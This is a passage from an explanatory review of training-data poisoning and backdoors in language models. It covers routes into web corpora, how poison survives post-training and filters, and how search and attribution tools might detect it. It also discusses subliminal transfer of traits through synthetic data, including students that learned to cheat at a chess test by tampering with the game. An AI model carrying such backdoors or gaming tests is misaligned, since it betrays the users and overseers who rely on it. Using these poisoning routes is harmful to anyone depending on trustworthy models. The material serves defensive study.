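A possible explanation is that post-training removes a backdoor when it teaches the opposite behaviour in similar situations. Safety training contains many harmful requests with refusals, and the stand-in for safety training contained German questions with English answers. Few developers would think to include examples that teach an agent not to run a program when a certain company's name appears in a file path. This explanation fits most but not all of the results. Zhang and colleagues contrast their failed attack on safety with *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that safety training did not remove them.

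The engineer therefore can't assume that post-training has removed the effect of the poisoned text. If she fine-tunes the model herself on a few thousand old letters, none of them will contain the prankster's "plomberry", so the fine-tuning won't directly break the link between that word and the pancakes.

### A poisoned model with a matching hash

If these researchers had used software as strict as Gensyn's, someone else could have rerun the training of any of their poisoned models and obtained the same weights, including the backdoor. Matching weights would therefore not have been evidence that the model had no backdoor.

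Such a rerun would be affordable. Hu and colleagues pretrained the 4-billion-weight agent in 4.5 days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or 72 GPU-days. At an assumed $4 an hour per chip, a rerun would cost about $7,000, or perhaps $35,000 to $50,000 if reproducible arithmetic made it five to seven times slower.

Zhang and colleagues planned something similar for the poisoned documents. Their program generates them from fixed pseudorandom choices, so anyone with the code can produce an exact copy. Because the files are large, the researchers said they might publish only the hashes, which others could use to confirm that their copies match.

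A match does establish which corpus an inspector has to search, but less poison makes that search harder. In Open-1B's corpus, 250 documents would be about one in 1.3 million. Even knowing the trigger might not help. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the corpus. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and scores on standard tests did not fall. The researchers developed the technique so that dataset owners could prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use it too.

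### From experiments to released models

The models in these experiments are small, which is a serious objection to applying the results to the most capable systems. Nobody in these studies poisoned the pretraining of a model with more than 13 billion weights, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because their attacks succeeded more often as model size increased. But all three of their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smaller ones trained for longer relative to their size, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of this difference from the effect of size.

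The objection has less force for models that outsiders can reproduce. Open-1B and Marin-8B are both within the range of sizes tested. Their training length differs more from the experiments, with Open-1B trained on about 250 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 10 to 40 in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor, so a long run might weaken the effect of early poison. But Zhang and colleagues' smallest model trained on about 165 tokens per weight, and its gibberish backdoor survived. Many developers also end pretraining with a stage of carefully selected text, and Hu and colleagues say that its effect on poison is unknown.

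Inserting the poison directly into a finished corpus is also artificial. Outsiders would have to get their pages collected and past the filters, and many would presumably fail, so the experiments are a poor estimate of how often outsiders would succeed. They are more realistic for a dishonest publisher, who can put documents anywhere in the corpus and then invite everyone to reproduce the result.

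The researchers also chose the triggers and knew what to test for. This fairly measures what an attacker could achieve, because a real attacker would also know the trigger. It gives little evidence of how often an ordinary user would set off the backdoor. A user might never encounter a rare string unless someone targeted them with it, but a file path or product name could come up in normal use.

To get better evidence, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers put harmless backdoors into large training runs and measure what remains at the end. A fully open developer could do this in public. For example, it could add a few hundred documents that teach the model to name a particular flower when a prompt contains a certain nonsense word, disclose this in the documentation, and let anyone test the model after each training stage.

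## Getting poison into a public corpus, and finding it there

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison straight into a finished corpus. An outsider, such as the prankster with the pancake pages, has to get it past other people's crawlers and filters, usually without knowing which pages a developer will collect. If it gets through, anyone who wants to judge the model has to find the poison among hundreds of millions of other documents.

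### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, gave the first practical demonstration that an outsider with very little money could poison datasets that developers use. They began with image collections that contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and whoever buys such a domain can serve any picture from it. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections.

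To find out whether people still downloaded such collections, the researchers bought several expired domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only error messages. They then replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

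Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, through the official snapshots that developers train on. English snapshots start on fixed days twice a month, and the software copies articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article, and make an edit just before. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but about a third of the corrections take more than an hour, and the snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into an English snapshot, and that the median for the other languages they examined would be 8.2%.

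At that rate, about 3,800 edits would leave 250 altered articles in the English snapshot. Wikipedia would probably ban the attacker long before then. The estimate is also untested, because the researchers made no edits.

Six collections began publishing a hash for every image after Carlini and colleagues suggested it, so that users could discard images that had changed. Harmless changes also alter the hash, though. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash.

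The training corpus of a reproducible model has to be a fixed file, because anyone who trained on altered downloads would get different weights. This protects the corpus from changes after publication, but it also preserves any poison that was already there, even from a Wikipedia edit that lasted ten minutes.

### From a comment box to a training corpus

Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern corpus. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which is also the source of both web collections in Open-1B's corpus. Carlini and colleagues expected Common Crawl to be harder to protect than Wikipedia, because nobody reviews changes to the pages and there is no trusted original to compare them with.

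An attacker doesn't need to own any of those pages, since many of them let visitors leave comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimate the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in a training corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

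= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 Common Crawl pages for signs of a comment system. On saved copies of such pages, the researchers replaced real comments with poisoned questions and answers of about 38 words. They ran a program that developers use to strip menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the comments remained. Finally, they applied the Dolma 3 filters. Simple rules on things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% passed all three.

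These filters judge whole pages, so a short comment makes little difference to the result. A comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed every stage. The researchers had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but the share that passed did not rise significantly.

To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section and the attacker can skip them, leaving only about 6,300 that would need a comment.

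Other obstacles would raise the number. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of the pages with comments let people comment without an account. The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. The crawler also has to return to the page after the comment appears.

The figure of 250 favors the attacker, because the documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment had about 1,680 tokens each, whereas a 38-word comment has about 50. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match that experiment, and would have to post about 210,000 to get them. Spammers work on this scale, but posting more comments makes it more likely that someone will notice.

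Advertisements looked like another way in, because advertisers can place text on thousands of sites without asking each owner. It failed completely. In more than a million advertising slots on Common Crawl pages, the researchers found no text advertisements at all. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement only loads when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores the page without running it. The researchers then opened 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most advertisements now appeared, but inside separate frames that text extraction doesn't reach. The little text outside those frames consisted of automatic link suggestions and stray code, none of it written by advertisers. (The researchers did not test sponsored articles, which site owners approve themselves.)

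Openness can help attackers. Anyone can download the Dolma 3 filters and test a poisoned text on them before posting it, and a fully open developer also reveals which sources it uses. Graf and colleagues raise this concern but have not measured how much an attacker would gain. Their attempt to tune comments to the filters suggests that the gain may be small, at least for comments.

### What the poisoned comments did to models

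Graf and colleagues also trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one rival over another, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. To measure the effect, they compared the probability the model assigned to a statement praising the favoured company with the probability it assigned to the same statement with the names swapped. In models trained on clean text, the statement praising the favoured company had the higher probability slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate, before and after instruction tuning, a kind of post-training on worked answers. The worked answers contained no poison.

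| Weights | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning and the largest only 14%. The test had just 20 questions for each of three pairs of rivals, so the one or two points that remain in the larger models may be chance. Even the smaller amount of poison, 0.001% of the training text, would be a lot for someone posting comments. For the largest model, it is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 surviving comments.

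Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in their backdoored agents. After post-training, the largest model was by far the most likely to run the attacker's program. The results are compatible, because the experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

Instruction tuning changes how a model gives ordinary answers, including those affected by a preference between two carmakers. If the worked answers are careful and balanced, the preference may fade even though none mentions Citroën. A triggered command, by contrast, only matters in a situation that the clean examples never include. Larger models may be better at keeping such an exception separate from their normal behaviour, though neither experiment tested this.

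The studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two ready-made statements, so a model could score highly without writing either. Hu and colleagues' agents had to write a whole command correctly, which larger models are presumably better at. Allowing 32 attempts per prompt doesn't explain the trend, because success on a single attempt also rose sharply with model size.

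The format of the poison doesn't offer a simple explanation either. For the agents, plain prose worked far better than imitation conversations. But in Graf and colleagues' largest model, poison with question-and-answer labels kept a small effect after instruction tuning, while poison without them had no measurable effect.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that planted product preferences survived post-training in experiments with models of up to 7 billion weights, several times the size of any that Graf and colleagues trained. It is therefore too early to conclude that large models lose planted opinions. Researchers could learn more by planting both an opinion and a triggered command in the same models and putting them through the same post-training.

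### Faulty text that passes the filters

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on two image collections in 2022 and found none. Since then, opponents of AI have built poisoning tools and promoted them openly. One such tool, Poison Fountain, is a service that generates faulty text and code. Website owners can set their servers to send this material to AI companies' crawlers in place of the real page.

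Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from the service. They checked 322 by hand and found errors in 68%. One of the flawed responses was a fluent baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. They then ran the text through their own reconstructions of the filters behind the public corpora FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline. The table shows how much of it passed, with two kinds of genuine text for comparison.

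| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Unfiltered web pages did worse than Poison Fountain under two of the filters because only 28% of the pages were in English. The DCLM-Baseline filters removed nearly everything, good or bad, and no filter removed a text because it was wrong. Most of the Poison Fountain text that failed broke a rule that most words must contain a letter, and real technical documentation broke that rule even more often.

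Filters modelled on those for StarCoder2, a programming model, removed little of the faulty code. They passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Of the code samples that the researchers had checked, 66.5% contained errors before filtering and 65.2% did afterwards.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested poison from three earlier attack studies, each alongside its clean original. The three sets were film reviews with a rare trigger word, code for corrupting programming assistants, and conversations for planting a universal trigger that disables a model's safety training. The pass rates for poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests more poisoned versions passed than clean ones. The trigger word in the film reviews changed the pass rate by 3.4 points in one test, but only because of a filter for improbable text,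 which the published filter sets leave out.

This is unsurprising, since nobody designed these filters to find poison. But Gensyn relied on filters of this kind for Open-1B's corpus. One of them, the FineWeb-Edu grader, gave Poison Fountain's text an average educational-value score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. Gensyn's cut-off of 3 would exclude a typical page of either kind.

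So far, little of this material seems to have reached training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three such tools in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and most of the others came from Nepenthes, a trap that feeds crawlers endless pages of nonsense. They also searched more than 443 million documents from FineWeb and found a single Nepenthes page.

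Those counts cover only sites run by the tools' developers. When another website passes on Poison Fountain's output, the text appears under that website's address, so a search for the developers' sites misses it. Nobody in the study trained a model on any of the output, and its effect is unknown. Poison Fountain produces a different set of errors on every request and uses no trigger, so experiments in which 250 documents all taught the same habit are weak evidence of what it would do.

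### What a detector would have to achieve

Suppose that 250 of the 332.2 million documents in Open-1B's corpus are poisoned, and that someone has built a detector that flags 99% of poisoned documents and only 0.1% of clean ones. Then it flags

250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

332,200,000 × 0.001 ≈ 332,000 clean documents

Only about one flagged document in 1,340 is poisoned. Even so, such a detector would be extremely useful. At one minute each, reading the whole corpus would take about 5.5 million hours. Reading only the flagged documents would take about 5,500 hours, which three people could manage in a year. (A minute is enough only for a quick look, since the average web page in the corpus takes nearly four minutes to read.)

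The plan depends on readers recognising poison. A reader would probably notice the prankster's "plomberry" only after seeing several of the pages containing it together, and those pages would be scattered among 332,000 clean documents.

It also depends on a detector far better than the filters described above. In the published attacks, no set of filters removed poisoned documents at a rate more than 5.9 percentage points above the rate for their clean versions. A filter that removed 10% of clean documents and 15.9% of poisoned ones would remove 33 million clean documents and 40 poisoned ones.

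Language models might do better than simple filters, but the evidence is not encouraging. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions that human checkers had used to find errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92. About two thirds of the documents contained errors, so this task was much easier than finding one poisoned document in 1.3 million.

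### Searching for something in particular

Searching is much easier for someone who already knows what to look for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found one page among 443 million because they knew which site it came from and FineWeb is public. They confirmed it was the right page by matching its capture time, to the second, with Common Crawl's record.

Searching for a known piece of text is also fast, even in a huge corpus. A program can list every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of "plomberry" are then next to each other, and the program can find them by repeatedly halving the list. For 17 trillion positions, that takes about 44 halvings. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a compressed index based on this idea. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine, and can count a short string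 in under half a second. Their index already covers DCLM-Baseline, where Gensyn got two thirds of Open-1B's tokens.

Xu and colleagues used the index to look for leaked test questions, and they keep a public bulletin of the leaks they find in new web crawls. Someone could do the same for poison. Whenever a researcher discovered a new trigger or malicious command, a program could search every indexed corpus for it within minutes and publish the results.

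Someone who doesn't know the trigger can search for rare strings that recur in unusually similar surroundings. "Plomberry", for example, always comes just before a pancake recipe, whereas a rare surname appears in varied contexts. But the web is full of part numbers, usernames and standard phrases that also recur in similar surroundings, so the search would return a long list of mostly harmless strings. An attacker can also avoid rare strings altogether. The more effective trigger for Hu and colleagues' agents was a file path containing a company's name.

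Exact search misses a passage that the attacker has reworded. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that also finds similar phrases, and reports indexing the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu in about 54 hours, so approximate search is practical at this scale. However, approximate search returns more irrelevant results, and the searcher still has to know roughly what text to look for.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's answer instead. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps those made up of the least common words, and shows up to ten source documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. If an agent issued a command to download a program from an unknown server, the tool could show which training documents contained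 that command.

Tracing output to matching training documents has limits as a way of finding poison. Somebody has to set off the backdoor before there is any output to trace. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer, because the model may have learned the same thing elsewhere. Small changes can hide the source too. In code tests reported in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), each renamed variable or function broke up the match, and in longer passages the true source no longer came first in the results.

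The table gives a rough idea of which searches suit which kinds of poison. It is a judgement based on how the tools work, because their developers did not test them on poisoned corpora.

| Kind of poison | Most promising search | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Scan for very improbable text | The web contains a lot of harmless gibberish |
| Ordinary text after an invented word | Look for rare strings in similar surroundings | Too many innocent suspects |
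| A malicious command | Search for the command or the server's address | Manuals contain many similar commands |
| One comment posted on many sites | Look for repeated passages | The attacker can reword each copy |
| An opinion or false rule in plain prose | Approximate search on the subject | Someone has to know the subject and what is true |
| Text that teaches a secret response without containing it, as in *Winter Soldier* | None of these | There is no telltale string in the corpus |

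A public corpus also lets people with different knowledge search for different things. A drug company can check the statements about its products, and a security firm can check the addresses in download commands. Speakers of a smaller language can read a sample of the text in that language, where Graf and colleagues think poison could more easily make up a large share. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls to find comments added between them. With a private corpus, only the developer can run these checks.

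### A false rule in plain prose

Suppose an attacker wants a model to tell doctors that a certain drug is safe at the full dose for patients with kidney disease, when it isn't. The attacker writes 250 different pages on kidney disease, each mentioning the false claim in passing. The pages contain no trigger and share no sentence. A search for the drug's name might also return thousands of honest pages, some of them out of date or mistaken. Someone with medical training would have to read them all, and could do that only if they already suspected this drug.

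Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them, but this doesn't reliably remove poison. Graf and colleagues tested it on several kinds. Random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, but the claim that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3%. In a set of harmful questions and answers with a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents and the trigger in 6.7%. Rewriting mostly removed the poison that was easiest to search for. It also reworded what was left, so an exact search for the original sentences could miss it.

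The most effective poison for Hu and colleagues' agents was also prose, but unlike the false rule about the drug, it would have left an exact command to search for. A model can hardly learn to issue such a command if it appears nowhere in the training text. A searcher could list every server address that appears in a download command and investigate those found in many unrelated documents.

A searcher could also compare sources. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture's caption only if the same pairing appears on many different websites, and factual claims could be checked in a similar way. If 250 planted pages say that the drug is safe at the full dose and 20,000 others say that it isn't, the disagreement is easy to see once someone looks for it. But if only 100 genuine pages mention a rarely used drug, the planted pages would be in the majority.

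## Synthetic data with traits that inspection misses

Other models wrote some of the text in current corpora. Such synthetic data can pass on a habit of the model that wrote it, the teacher model, even if no sentence in the data has anything to do with the habit. Reading the data may therefore not reveal the problem, whereas someone who suspects a web page about kidney drugs can read it and look for the false claim.

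### How model-written text enters a corpus

For pretraining, a developer may have a teacher model rewrite web pages in better prose. About two thirds of the planted claims about rival companies survived this process. For post-training, teacher models write sample instructions and answers for the new model to imitate. They also write reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions to math or programming problems that teach the new model to work step by step.

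Some or all of a training corpus can be synthetic. *TabOmics*, the small model for biological data tables, was pretrained only on synthetic tables, about 2.46 million of them for its later version. A program generated those tables, whereas another model, with its own training history, usually generates the synthetic data for language models.

### Retraining and regenerating

The corpus of a model with synthetic data has two parts:

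*D* = *D*₀ + *T*(*p*, *r*)

*D*₀ is the human-written text, *T* is the teacher, *p* is the set of prompts, and *r* is the random numbers the teacher used to generate text. Retraining the student means downloading the finished *D* and rerunning the training, whereas regenerating the data means running *T* on *p* and *r* and checking whether the same text comes out.

Regenerating the synthetic data exactly is harder, because a language model samples one token at a time and each token affects the ones after it. If a rounding difference changes one token, the rest of the answer may be completely different. The developer has usually filtered the output too, often using another model as a judge, in which case an exact repeat also requires that model.

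| Teacher | Can outsiders retrain on the published text? | Can outsiders regenerate the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Yes | Yes, with the prompts, random numbers and repeatable arithmetic |
| Open-weight model | Yes | Yes, on the same conditions, but they can't trace how the teacher learned |
| Closed model, still on sale | Yes | No, they can only get similar text |
| Closed model, withdrawn | Yes | No |
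| Developer's unpublished model | Yes | No |

Stanford's 2023 Alpaca instruction dataset belongs in the fourth row. Its answers came from an OpenAI model that the company has since withdrawn. Anyone can still train on the answers and get a matching hash, but no outsider can check how the model generated them.

Regenerating the synthetic text would catch some things that retraining on it can't. In many of the experiments below, the teacher is an ordinary model with one extra line in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of a conversation. A publisher could add such a line, name the ordinary model as the teacher and publish the text. The retrained student would still match the published one bit for bit. Only someone who regenerated the text without the extra line would notice that it differed from the published text.

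TabOmics shows how easily the ability to regenerate training data gets lost, even when the generating program is public and training takes little compute (2.4 GPU-days for the later version). Its developers had left one source of randomness uncontrolled, Python's hash seed, which affects the order of some collections of items. They fixed it only after they had finished the earlier version and the base stage of the later one, which accounts for about 98% of the later version's tables. The program made the tables during training, so there was no finished corpus to use instead. The loss does little harm here because a reviewer can still read the program and see what sort of tables it makes, which nobody can do with a teacher model.

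### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Cloud's team gave a teacher a system prompt that told it to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a student on what was left. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls 48 percentage points more often than before.

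The same thing happened with program code and worked mathematics instead of numbers. Teachers that the researchers had fine-tuned to behave badly in general also passed on that behavior through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher has since moved a small distance δ. For any input, its output now differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one small step changes its weights by

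Δ = η *J*ᵀ(*J*δ)

where η is the step size. To find out whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

δ · Δ = η |*J*δ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, whatever the input is about. Training on lists of numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the love of owls is part of the difference between the two. If the student had started from different weights, its step would use its own matrix *K*, and δ · *K*ᵀ(*J*δ) can have either sign.

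Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. The proof covers a single, sufficiently small training step, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its strength after a real fine-tuning run. It also explains why teacher and student had to come from the same base model in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

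### Backdoors and cheating at chess

Most of the literature is about animal preferences, such as a harmless love of owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a trait closer to the backdoors discussed earlier. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 9 billion weights to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They then had it write number sequences, which contained no names or French, and trained student models built from the same base model on about 90,000 of them.

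The students answered each of 400 questions once. On average, they answered in French 23.5% of the time when the question contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's name or no name. The three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students still averaged 20.2% on women's names that the teacher had not seen in training, so they had learned something like the rule itself.

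This result is alarming for anyone who hopes to find backdoors by searching a corpus, since the data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour, but two details make it less so. First, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry far more information than the tokens it wrote, and a published corpus normally contains only the text. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on text alone, they needed 4.5 million sequences. The first French answers to questions with women's names appeared after about 3.4 million, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. Second, in the main experiment they kept only the half of the number sequences that were most typical of the backdoored teacher, which an attacker would have reason to do but an honest developer would not.

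They also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess test that a model can win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games (64 games for each of three students), compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students, too, learned from the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and say they haven't established how much the effect matters in practice.

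### What carries the trait

Most researchers now think the trait is transmitted through small statistical patterns in the teacher's choices and has little to do with the meaning of the text. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. The noise should have weakened the effect if it depended on meaningful associations, such as a teacher that prefers cats writing more nines because cats have nine lives. The result suggests that the effect depends on accidental connections in the weights, which teacher and student share.

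Researchers agree less on the details. One proposal from 2025 was token entanglement, in which a model's internal representations of two tokens, such as "owl" and "087", overlap, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect can occur without entanglement. They traced most of it to divergence tokens, the few places in the data where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. Hiding those tokens from the student during training removes most of the effect.

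*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns to imitate a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's answers in one direction when added to its internal state, and that traits a vector can't induce don't transfer. Hadley and Gultepe found that pattern in students whose teachers had received their trait through a steering vector, but not in students of teachers with a system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found another gap in the account when they trained a student, again through unrelated text, to predict the output of a small random network. On familiar kinds of input, the student and a steering vector fitted directly to the task each explained just under 40% of the variation. On inputs that fell between the familiar values, the vector explained 11% and the student 29%.

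These accounts are partly compatible, because divergence tokens belong to the data and steering vectors to the student. But the evidence also seems to depend on the model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) took number sequences from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw that matched the biased teacher only in how often each number came first in its answers. Small Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo models acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models. An inspector who compared number frequencies would therefore have a fair chance of detecting the trait with one family of models and a poor chance with another.

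### Teachers from another family

Whether this threatens a typical open model depends on whether the model and the teacher share a base. A model pretrained from its own random seed shares no base with another company's teacher. The table shows results for teachers and students from different families.

| Source | Teacher → student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen → Nemotron | Letter counting 9.5% correct, against 9.3% for a control student |
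| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | OLMo → Qwen | Names cats in 1.2% of answers, against 2.0% before |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Qwen → OLMo | Names cats in 1.7% of answers, against 1.5% before |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia ↔ OLMo | 14% of students beat every control, by a median of 2.5 points over their matched controls |

Tang and colleagues' test was more sensitive than the others because they trained thousands of students with many different settings and counted how many showed a stronger preference than any control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, and the median gain was 35.3 points. With different starting weights and a different data order, the share was 19% and the median gain was 0.8 points, though one student gained 61.1. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came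 after training long enough to impair the students' command of language.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar difference with larger models. After training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. A shared base is probably not strictly required, but the effect is usually weak without one.

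Number sequences may also be the wrong test, since training corpora are mostly prose. The same paper cites two studies in which traits passed between model families more readily through natural language. Gisler and colleagues point out that hints of the trait remained in one study's text despite filtering. The student models might have learned the trait from those hints in the ordinary way, and a careful reader might have found them.

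A shared base is common in some situations, though. Developers often use one version of a model to generate training data for the next, and many smaller projects fine-tune an open-weight model on text from a larger model in the same family. An engineer who fine-tunes Qwen for clinical letters on answers from another version of Qwen would be close to the conditions of the experiments.

### Paraphrases that pass every check

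Gisler and colleagues tested whether content checks could stop the transfer in ordinary prose. They asked a teacher model with a preference for one animal to write faithful paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy and discarded those scoring 0.95 or lower out of 1. The researchers also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal. A third model rechecked a sample and rejected only about 2%.

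They fine-tuned each student on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. Students named their teacher's favourite more often than students of a teacher without one did, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point increase for owls could have been chance.

The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. Nearly all the paraphrases stayed insulting, but the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. In the same test with eagles, the preference for eagles rose by 12.8 points.

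The experiment has limits. The researchers read some of the paraphrases but did not systematically check their accuracy by hand, the same 1,000 sentences came up about ten times each, and teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a closed OpenAI model. But a developer who has a model rewrite web pages does much the same thing on a larger scale, and the usual quality checks are no stricter than the researchers' were.

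### Tracing a trait to its examples

If reading the data doesn't help, one can try to measure what each example does to the student. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three methods of this kind. The most successful, EK-FAC, estimates the influence of a training example *z* on a suspicious answer *q* as

influence(*z*, *q*) ≈ *g*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*q*)

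where *g* is the gradient and *H* corrects for how sensitive the model is to changes in different weights. A high value means that *z* pushes the student towards the suspicious answer.

Weckbecker and colleagues ranked number sequences in this way for three models, with 1, 3 and 7 billion weights, and three animals each. They trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth. A score of 1 means that the two students differed by as much as the full subliminal effect, and 0 means that the ranking was useless. When they ranked individual tokens, EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30. When they ranked whole sequences, as a developer would need to do to delete documents, the score was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. With the Qwen model, removing the highest-ranked sequences eliminated a preference for dogs but worked much less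 well for elephants. The researchers could not explain the difference.

All three methods also need an example of the suspicious answer, so they can't help someone who doesn't know what to suspect. Filtering by divergence tokens often worked better, but it needs several versions of the teacher with other traits, which an auditor would rarely have.

### Finding an unknown trait

Egan and colleagues have a method, STIFLE, that doesn't require knowing the trait. It assumes that a teacher's quirk affects everything it writes in about the same way, while useful skills vary from task to task. They had one teacher write ten datasets, including number sequences, lists of names, solutions to mathematical problems and summaries of news stories. They fine-tuned the same base model separately on each and recorded the change in its weights, Δ₁ to Δ₁₀. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* describes how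 much the changes vary in each direction, the method looks along

*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹Δ̄

Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the datasets differ and preserves those they share. For a fair test, the researchers calculated *û* from nine datasets and applied it to the student trained on the tenth.

On every task where they measured performance, a correction of suitable strength removed the preference and left the student about as good at its task. To discover what the trait was, they made the correction several times too strong, and the model began to mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. This is a little odd, because a correction that large overshoots in the opposite direction. An even stronger correction produced gibberish.

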